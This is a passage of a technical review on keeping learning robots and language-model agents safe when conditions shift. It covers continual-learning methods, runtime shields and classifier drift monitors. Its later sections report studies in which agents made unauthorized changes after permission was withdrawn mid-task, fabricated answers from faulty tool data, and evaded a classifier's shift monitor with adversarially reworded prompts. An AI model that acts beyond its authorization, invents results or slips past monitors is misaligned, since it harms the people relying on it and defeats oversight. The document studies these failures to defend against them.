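| Continued updates | Slow, because old data still shape the policy | Best, because the policy is seldom far wrong | Works while old examples remain in memory |

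Tighter limits should nearly always come first. On a waxed floor, a top speed of 1.4 meters per second immediately makes the old braking rule safe, which leaves time to choose among the other responses. But a speed limit can't fix a policy with the wrong goal, so if yellow tape now marks a no-go area, a slow robot will still drive into it.

A stored policy is dangerous if the robot matches it to the wrong regime, so the robot should try it at low speed first. Restarting learning after an alarm, as DARLING does, removes misleading experience but also safe behavior that still applies. The robot must then relearn not to hit shelves, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in an occupied warehouse.

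Continued updating can erase old skills. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in turn. Agents using the PPO and Drama algorithms lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking after the switch to diagonal parking. Agents using SAC, which trains on a buffer of past experience, kept the skill until new samples replaced the old ones. A buffer therefore has to cover the time until a regime returns. At one stop every ten seconds, a buffer of 200,000 stops covers 23 days, so a robot that meets fresh wax once a month would lose its last examples about a week before it needed them.

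### Safe learning across announced changes

Coursey and colleagues tested whether existing methods can stay safe and remember old skills at the same time. They want an agent to earn as much as possible on its current task under two conditions. Its reward on every earlier task must stay close to the best it achieved there, and its expected cost must stay under the limit on all tasks. They used three simulated benchmarks:

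- **Damaged half-cheetah.** A two-legged runner earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 3.21 meters per second. Over eight stages of a million steps each, it loses its front or back leg and gets it back.
- **Damaged ant.** A four-legged robot loses both front or both back legs on the same schedule. Its speed limit is 2.62 meters per second.
- **Coffee mug.** A robot arm learns to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, with two million steps for each, and then repeats the sequence. A mug stands in the way, and the cost is its tilt in degrees.

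PPO, a standard learning algorithm, served as the baseline. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are safe methods that limit expected cost. Of the two continual-learning methods, one adds elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to PPO and the other experience replay. Coursey and colleagues built two methods of their own on top of PPO with EWC.

Safe EWC subtracts the cost from the reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − β · C(s, a), with β = 5

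On the half-cheetah, a step just above the speed limit then earns less than standing still. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward alone and changes how it measures the importance of each weight:

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ [1/(cₙ + 1)] · (∂ log p(yₙ|xₙ) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here xₙ is a recorded observation, yₙ is the action taken, and cₙ is the cost of that action. Actions with higher costs count for less, so training can more freely change the weights that produce them.

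Each cell below gives reward, forgetting and total cost, in that order. For the mug, the success rate replaces reward. Forgetting is the share of the learned improvement that an agent has lost when it returns to a task.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Coffee mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 0.24 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 0.02 / 9,181 | 89% / 0.44 / 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 0.59 / 496 | 2,709 / 0.30 / 886 | 85% / 0.56 / 68,818 |
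| PPO-Lag | 1,554 / 0.28 / 831 | 2,676 / 0.00 / 1,010 | 12% / 0.03 / 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 / 0.24 / 577 | 2,689 / 0.01 / 801 | 1% / −0.62 / 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 / 0.24 / 6,423 | 3,645 / 0.01 / 11,062 | 88% / 0.37 / 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 / 0.17 / 667 | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.18 / 393 | 2,690 / 0.05 / 312 | 14% / 0.07 / 25,014 |
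| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 / 0.22 / 6,294 | 3,740 / 0.01 / 11,209 | 79% / 0.51 / 126,259 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both running robots and earned about as much reward as the safe methods. On the mug task, its success rate fell to 14%. Its low cost there is weak evidence that it learned to do the task safely, because an arm that seldom completes its task may also seldom come near the mug. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost on the mug task and almost never succeeded.

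Cost-Fisher EWC was about as unsafe as plain EWC. This may be because the cost on the running robots is 0 or 1, so the factor 1/(cₙ + 1) in its formula never falls below one half. The method also doesn't penalize unsafe actions on the current task.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. On the half-cheetah, the results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last reported digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak, but it more likely had no effect, because recorded costs are fixed numbers, and adding a fixed number to a loss doesn't change the gradient used for training. A builder who adds a safety penalty should check that it changes the robot's behavior.

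### Why old skills and safety constraints conflict

EWC preserves behavior that earned reward in the past. The ant earns reward by running fast, which also breaks its speed limit, so EWC can preserve the speeding along with the skill. On the ant task, PPO with EWC earned 11% more reward than PPO alone and incurred 20% more safety cost, although safety costs varied widely between runs.

A robot can also start violating a constraint that has stayed the same when the robot or its task changes. Violations rose at the start of each new task under all the methods. Violations under CPO jumped when the arm moved from the faucet to the button, and jumped again when the arm later returned to the button.

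Sometimes no policy can keep both the old skill and the constraint. When a matte waxed floor looks just like concrete, a robot has to use the same braking rule on both, so it gives up some speed or some safety until it can tell them apart.

These experiments all used announced changes, so they don't test unannounced shifts. Safe EWC computes importance from the last episode before the boundary. With the mug, an episode lasts 500 steps, so if the signal came 500 steps late, the whole sample would come from the new task. The constraints also applied only on average, which can hide a burst of violations after each change. Coursey and colleagues list imperfect task detection as an open question, and they expect subtle changes to be harder to detect but easier to adapt to. Learning may be easier after a subtle change, but the change can still do more total harm than an obvious one before it is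 detected.

Evidence from physical robots is also about averages. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, a method that trains a policy in varied simulations and then penalizes changes to the policy's important parameters. In robot experiments, the method reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control.

### LILAC+: constraints that follow the regime

A fixed constraint can become unsafe after a change even if the agent remembers it perfectly. LILAC+, a system by Tomashevskiy, therefore adjusts the constraints to the current regime and to a forecast of the next ones. In its test, a simulated car merged onto a highway, and the regime consisted of traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise. The car's actions had to satisfy three kinds of constraint:

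- **Context-based constraints** set the minimum gaps, the time to collision and the closing speed for the current and forecast traffic.
- **Adaptation-speed constraints** tighten those values when the ratio ρ, described earlier, exceeds 1, meaning that conditions may change faster than the agent can safely adapt.
- **Soft-to-hard constraints** turn a budget for total harm into a limit for the next step.

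The limit for the next step is

τ = (B/N) · 1/(1 + αR + β · max(0, ρ − 1))

where B is the remaining budget, N the number of steps left, R the predicted risk, and α and β set how strongly the limit reacts. With a budget of 2 for 1,000 steps, the basic limit is 0.002 per step. If α, β and R are all 1 and ρ is 2, the limit falls to a third of that. If the car proposes an action that breaks any constraint, LILAC+ substitutes a permitted one or a conservative fallback.

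| Method | Violations per run | Reward | Total clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 | 1,913 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest but reduced the reward by another 8%. It had fewer violations despite keeping less clearance than the fixed constraints, which suggests that its caution was better timed.

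But the detector in this test read the regime directly from the simulator. The car never had to infer that traffic had become denser, so the results don't reflect detection delays or misidentified regimes. The forecast was based on how often one regime had followed another and was weighted toward the current regime continuing, so it would not predict a change with no precedent, such as a floor's first waxing. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that wrong estimates can produce the wrong constraints, especially after abrupt or unfamiliar changes.

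A separate method, from *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), works without this privileged view. It infers the regime from the car's movements at the start of each episode, forecasts a range of plausible regimes, sized from past forecasting errors, and requires actions to be safe across that range. This substantially reduced collisions. However, the regime changed only between episodes, so the start of each episode signaled when to check for a new one, a signal that a robot on a freshly waxed floor doesn't get.

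### Testing a new policy before using it

For gradual change, the builder can keep the old policy in charge until a new one has passed a test. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, present such a test, called SPIN. It aims to ensure that

P(future performance of new policy ≥ future performance of old policy) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted chance of a bad update. SPIN works as follows:

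1. **Split the data.** It uses some past episodes to find a promising new policy and others to test it. Otherwise a policy that happened to fit the noise could pass.
2. **Replay the past.** It estimates how the new policy would have done in each episode by reweighting the recorded rewards. Rewards count for more if the new policy was more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions.
3. **Forecast.** It fits a curve to these estimates over time and extends it into the future.
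4. **Measure the uncertainty.** It flips the signs of the curve's errors at random and refits the curve, many times over. The spread of the results gives bounds on the forecast.
5. **Decide.** It does the same for the old policy, and switches only if the new policy's lower bound is above the old policy's upper bound.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method chose a policy that did worse than the old one. The target was at most 5%.

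| Method | No change | Slow change | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test did worst when change was slow, because it reached the confidence level needed to switch but was mistaken. Under fast change, the rewards fluctuated so much that it seldom reached that level. SPIN stayed close to its target, missing it slightly under faster change. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the ordinary test and SPIN improved performance by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%.

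SPIN isn't suited to sudden changes, such as a floor waxed overnight, because it assumes performance changes smoothly. The reweighting becomes unreliable over long episodes. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, that episode gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and can dominate the estimate. The reweighting also requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action, which isn't true of a robot whose shield blocks dangerous actions.

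SPIN only compares the new policy with the old one, so if the old policy has started to hit shelves, a new one that hits fewer can pass. A robot's builder should also require the new policy's predicted violation rate to stay below a fixed limit.

### What restores normal operation

A quiet period is weak evidence that caution can end, because slow driving hides the problem. After 300 stops without a violation at half a meter per second, the robot has shown that its violation rate at that speed is below about 1%, but it has shown nothing about 2 meters per second. It should measure its stopping distance and raise its speed in steps:

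1. **Rule out the worst case at half a meter per second.** The robot stops in about 2 centimeters on concrete and 25 on ice. With the good sensor, whose error is 4 centimeters, one stop is usually enough to tell them apart.
2. **Repeat the test at 1 meter per second.** The stopping distance is now about 8 centimeters on concrete and 25 on wax.
3. **Predict the stop from full speed.** Doubling the speed quadruples the distance and also the measurement error. After ten stops, the prediction has a standard error of 5 centimeters. Getting the same precision from tests at half a meter per second would take 160 stops.
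4. **Subtract a safety margin.** For 95% confidence this is about 8 centimeters. The robot returns to full speed only if the predicted clearance, less the margin, exceeds half a meter.

On concrete the prediction is 0.66 meters, so the robot passes with 0.58 meters. On wax it fails, and the speed limit stays until the robot learns to brake at 1.6 meters. The new rule leaves only 8 centimeters to spare, so confirming it takes about four times as many stops. The result applies only to the aisles where the robot ran its tests.

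*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) shows how a learned controller can improve while it is not in control. A Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler one that engineers have certified as safe. While the safe controller drives, the learned one proposes actions that are not carried out and trains on a simulation's predictions of their results. After about 71,000 such updates, the learned controller for a simulated rover made an unsafe proposal in 8 of 1,000 runs, down from 100. But if the simulation still assumes dry concrete when the ground is slippery, the controller can do well in simulation and slide as soon as it takes over, so the builder should refit the simulation first.

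### Avoiding rapid switching

If the same threshold triggers caution and ends it, small measurement errors can make the robot switch back and forth. Phan and colleagues avoid this with a stricter condition for returning. At full speed, their rover switches to the safe controller when an obstacle would be within 0.41 meters after the next step. It switches back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away. The rover covers 8 centimeters per step, so the gap between the two distances rules out another switch to the safe controller for at least four steps.

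A minimum waiting time also helps. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, keep a delivery robot's safe controller in charge for a fixed time after it takes over. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replace the fixed time with a test of the robot's state:

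V(x) ≤ α · c, with α between 0 and 1

V(x) measures how far the robot is from its intended position and heading, and c is the value of V at the edge of a region in which the safe controller has been proved stable. With α = 0.5, the robot must reduce V to half of c before the learned controller takes over again.

These rules establish that the robot has recovered its position, but it can be exactly on its path and still be on a waxed floor. So after an unannounced shift, it also needs evidence about the current conditions, such as the result of the braking test, and a waiting time that grows if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

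Suppose the robot wrongly returns to full speed after 20 minutes of caution, and its alarm takes three minutes to go off again. By the earlier estimate, each return adds about 0.35 violations. Over an eight-hour shift, the robot would return to full speed about 20 times, adding about 7 violations. If it doubled the cautious period each time the alarm went off again, it would return four times and add about 1.4.

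### When the alarm was false

Most alarms may be false. With an average run length of 10,000 stops, the robot raises about 26 false alarms a month. If the floor changes once a month, only about one alarm in 27 is correct. The robot should therefore tighten its limits as soon as an alarm is raised, but update its policy only after further evidence, such as a braking test or an inspection of the floor.

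When the alarm goes off, the builder should save the policy, the dynamics model and the alarm's reference data so that they can undo a mistaken update. The robot can then train a separate copy of the policy and label all data recorded after the alarm. If an inspection finds no change, and the old model still predicts new stops as well as it did before, the builder can restore the saved versions. The new data are still useful, since they come from the old regime. With EWC, the builder also has to delete the penalty stored at the false boundary. Otherwise 26 unnecessary penalties a month would make the network steadily harder to change.

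Limiting the update in advance gives more protection. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts from a list of the unsafe actions in each state of the old task. It computes a range for every weight within which the policy provably avoids all of those actions. After each training step, any weight that has left its range is moved back to the edge. In tests on a small frozen lake where the holes moved between tasks, all the methods learned the new lake perfectly. On the old lake, 10% of runs were safe after ordinary training, 60% with EWC and 100% with SafeAdapt.

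The guarantee covers only the old task, so it doesn't make the robot safe on wax. But after a false alarm, the robot still faces the old task, and the guarantee applies to every version of the policy produced in the meantime. The guarantee requires a finite list of states and actions. Anisimov and colleagues had one on small grids, but for a warehouse robot, someone would first have to divide its positions and speeds into steps.

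## Applying the methods to language-model agents and safety classifiers

A deployed language model usually works with fixed weights, so it can't overwrite an old skill the way a robot that keeps training can, but its surroundings still change. Suppose the warehouse has a purchasing agent, a language model that orders supplies through tool calls (requests to other software, such as a supplier's price list). At 9:00 the agent reads that a manager has approved an order for floor wax. The manager withdraws the approval at 9:10, and the agent places the order at 9:20. The regime changed at 9:10, during a single task. It would also change if the supplier began quoting prices without tax, if a new group of users wrote in another language, or if attackers found a new way to phrase harmful requests.

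The robot's builder could collect a few hundred normal stops as a reference, but requests to a language model vary much more, and the harmless ones change from day to day. A single task also leaves little time to collect evidence. CUSUM needed about 18 stops to detect a shift of one standard deviation, but the reference solutions for the tasks in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) took a median of seven tool calls. Unless a single reading is strong evidence, the task will be over before the alarm goes off.

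The agent's builder may also lack a numerical measure of safety. A robot can measure its clearance after every stop, but an unauthorized order looks just like an authorized one. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) withdrew permission just before agents changed a customer's record in three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Four of the five models made the unauthorized change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave all of those runs full credit because it only checks whether the final database matches the expected one.

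### Monitoring a safety classifier

A safety classifier scores each prompt for how likely it is to be harmful, and the service blocks prompts with high scores. Because one classifier handles all users, it produces enough readings for a statistical alarm. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such an alarm:

1. **Freeze a reference.** The monitor stores the first 100 or 200 scores, all from harmless prompts.
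2. **Compare.** It finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the reference scores and an equally long window of recent scores. If 95% of reference scores but only 60% of recent ones are below 0.1, the gap at that point is 0.35.
3. **Raise the alarm.** The threshold is the 97th percentile of the largest gaps in 50 streams of harmless prompts.
4. **Recalibrate.** After an alarm, a conformal method reweights old labeled examples to resemble the new prompts and resets the cutoffs. The classifier abstains when its score fits both labels or neither.

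Leong evaluated detection and recalibration separately. The detection test combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds, for 800 configurations. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, mostly harmful. The alarm went off in every one of these streams. In 86.8% of configurations, it went off only once the change had occurred and did not go off in a matched stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

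| Classifier | Reworded harmful prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Known jailbreaks | Prompts with an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

The table gives average delays, measured in prompts, over both window lengths. The hardest shift for DeBERTa was the easiest for Llama Guard, so a builder can't use tests on one classifier to predict the delay for another. The fifth kind of shift hid harmful text in long documents, but the test software cut off most of the harmful passages.

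These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. A classifier that correctly gives high scores to 300 harmful prompts will set off the alarm, so Leong describes the test as one of changed scores rather than lost accuracy. More worryingly, when Leong used only 22 prompts that had been altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe, the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 streams. The sample is small, but the problem is general because a successful attack produces the same low scores as harmless traffic.

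Harmful prompts also seldom replace all the harmless ones at once. In a simulation where they made up 12% of traffic, the window method detected only 55% of changes and took about 1,421 prompts, roughly 170 of them harmful. CUSUM detected every change and took about 88 prompts, about 11 of them harmful. When harmful prompts made up 4% of traffic, CUSUM took 931 prompts, about 37 of them harmful. It is less clear how well CUSUM handles varied harmless traffic, because its false-alarm rate on such traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

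Recalibration failed for three of the four classifiers. It aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the classifier's set of possible labels contains the right one 90% of the time. Like WATCH, the method gets its weights from a second model trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, here using their embeddings (the classifier's internal representations of the prompts). For those three classifiers, the second model separated old from new perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Coverage for Llama Guard on reworded prompts rose only from 17.5% to 19%. The weights did vary for DeBERTa, and its coverage rose from 39.5% to 78.5%.

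Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before this step raised Llama Guard's coverage on known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. Leong didn't repeat this for the other shifts or measure how often the classifiers abstained. The abstention rate matters because a classifier that always outputs both labels has perfect coverage but never gives a single answer.

A test with mixed harmless traffic shows how hard it is to get a clean reference. When Leong added ordinary conversations, code and creative writing, the window method's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. But to build that sample, Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa, the classifier under test, scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. The definition of normal traffic therefore depended partly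 on the classifier being tested. It would be better to have people label a random sample.

### When rules, tools and permissions change mid-task

In 2026, researchers published several tests of mid-task changes. Most make a tool fail or return wrong data, and only a few change a rule or a permission for the rest of the task.

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the agent chose one of four actions, and a hidden rule determined which was best. The agent could test the rule on any number of invented cases. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One relevant factor was replaced, and the effect of another was reversed. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9.

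Six of the eight models did clearly better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after it and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level at the end. Agents asked to state the rule before and after the change gave the same answer both times in 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible.

Requiring more tests raised the average number of different test cases from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. Repeating an old test seems more useful, because a different result is direct evidence of a change. Models that repeated more of their earlier tests in an episode tended to identify the change better, although this is only a correlation. The task was also harder than some real ones, because the agents could no longer see the cases they had already decided.

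Memory can make an agent slower to adapt. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a control system for robot agents that reuses memories of earlier jobs. After an unannounced rule change, the system relied on memories recorded under the old rule. When it could ask for help, it did no better in familiar situations than a simple lookup of similar past cases. In new situations, where it had no outdated memories to reuse, its utility was 0.167 higher than the lookup's.

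Whether agents react to a broken tool depends heavily on how it breaks. Kraishan injected one fault into each of 24 multi-step tasks and ran 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections were probably due to chance. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference. Each fault occurred only once, so retrying could fix it, unlike a lasting change.

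Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Fail* that recovery fell by around 37% when faults came without an error message, because models trusted the corrupted data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to the moment an agent first accepts faulty data. Using a second language model to check the tools' structured outputs reduced the number of invented answers.

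Lapsed permissions are a purer test of unannounced shifts because the tools keep working. In Santos-Grueiro's main experiment, agents had instructions to make a change only while it was still approved and the conditions for that approval still held. One of these then lapsed during the task. Depending on the version of the experiment, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status.

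| Model | Unauthorized changes, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. A notice worked very well for three of the models, so they could follow the rule once they knew the facts had changed. They rarely checked for changes themselves, except for GPT, which checked the status after 34 of the 36 changes. Even without the status tool, the agents' ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, yet in those cases GPT made 8 unauthorized changes and Gemma made 13.

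A notice can also come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the agent had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive. Robot policies that queue several movements at once have the same weakness.

### How often a monitor may step in

Since agents often miss a change, a builder might add a monitor that interrupts them when they seem unsure. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effects of such interruptions. They replayed 1,864 completed runs by two agents, based on Gemma and Qwen models, up to each step except the last. At each of these steps they tried four kinds of help, such as a prompt to reflect or an action written by a stronger model, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

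On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, 14 uncertainty measures together separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered its score by an average of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of help. Part of this loss is due to chance, because a replayed agent may act differently and a successful run's score can't improve.

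The loss limits how often a monitor can afford to step in. If the agent succeeds in a share q of runs, the monitor interrupts a share α of those, and each interruption costs h, then

average loss per run = q · α · h

Qwen succeeded in 65.5% of AppWorld runs. With the most harmful kind of help, interrupting at a random step makes 32% of otherwise successful runs fail, so interrupting every run would lose 0.655 × 0.32, or 21 percentage points of success. The monitor would have to rescue 61% of the failing runs to break even. If it interrupted only 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, it would lose 2.1 points and would have to rescue 6% of the failing runs.

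Li and colleagues build their monitor, VoS, around such a limit. VoS learns from the recorded endings to estimate how much the final score would improve if the agent got help at a given step. It steps in only if the estimate passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that VoS would interrupt between 5% and 30% of successful training runs. VoS improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and mode of use, by 7.8 points on average. Helping in every run lowered Qwen's score on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

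The estimate matters because the measures that best detect failing runs are not the best at identifying when to help. In runs that help could have rescued, the first clear error tended to come in the last third of the run, but help was most effective around the middle. A monitor that triggers only after an obvious mistake may therefore act too late, like the CoinRun agent that asked for help after passing the coin.

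None of these runs included an unannounced shift. After a harmful shift, the agent would succeed less often, so interruptions would spoil fewer successful runs. If Qwen's success rate fell to 30%, interrupting every run would break even if it rescued about 14% of the failures. A confirmed shift can therefore justify more frequent interruptions. But a limit calibrated on runs from before the shift may no longer hold, so the builder should check it on recent runs.

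Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, studied the choice between acting and stepping back. At each decision point in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools and users, an agent could ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The researchers copied the simulation at 1,036 such points, tried every permitted option and let the agent finish, which gave 3,115 outcomes. They scored each one as

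utility = task success − interaction cost − critical error

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization. A small language model learned to predict these outcomes and rank the options. This controller then chose the agent's next kind of action, while the agent worked out the details.

When the controller stayed active throughout, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then made the controller permanently return control to the agent after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23%, and the score rose to 0.034 above that of the agent alone. On unfamiliar tasks, agents of three sizes gained between 0.022 and 0.058. These gains are uncertain because most of the reported confidence intervals that allow for differences between task families included zero.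 The experiments also don't show whether the controller's choices were better than using one fixed action equally often.

Critical errors became more frequent, by 2.2 percentage points in the main test, but the score still rose because the agents completed more tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore call this a result about competence, not safety. Their formula gives a critical error the same weight as a failed task, so an agent that completes a task by making a critical error loses nothing overall, apart from the interaction cost. A builder whose agent can spend money should set a much higher penalty or block such actions.

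The controller also failed a small test that resembles an unannounced shift. Each of 24 pairs of cases had one version where a missing fact was available through the tools and another where only the user knew it. The controller preferred searching to asking the user in both versions of every pair. If a supplier removed its prices from the database, a controller like this might keep searching for them.

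### Checking permission at the moment of action

For permissions, the builder doesn't have to guess whether the agent is wrong. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action check its authorization in the same operation. The approval must still be valid and cover exactly this action, and the facts behind it must still hold. An earlier check isn't enough, because the manager could withdraw the approval between the check and the order. The check works like a shield, except that it reads the current facts instead of predicting them.

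In one test, agents had to fix a software bug and publish the result, but lost permission to publish to the live system partway through. When the service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system without permission in all 12 runs. With the full check, they never did, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a separate test area instead, as their instructions allowed.

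A refusal prevents the harm but doesn't ensure that the agent finds another way to do its job. In the main experiment, 42 of the protected runs still had a permitted way forward. GPT found it in 30 of them, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

The check also covers only facts that somebody has listed and keeps up to date. If the supplier began to quote prices without tax, the purchasing agent could overspend on an order whose approval was still valid, unless the approval also capped the final cost.
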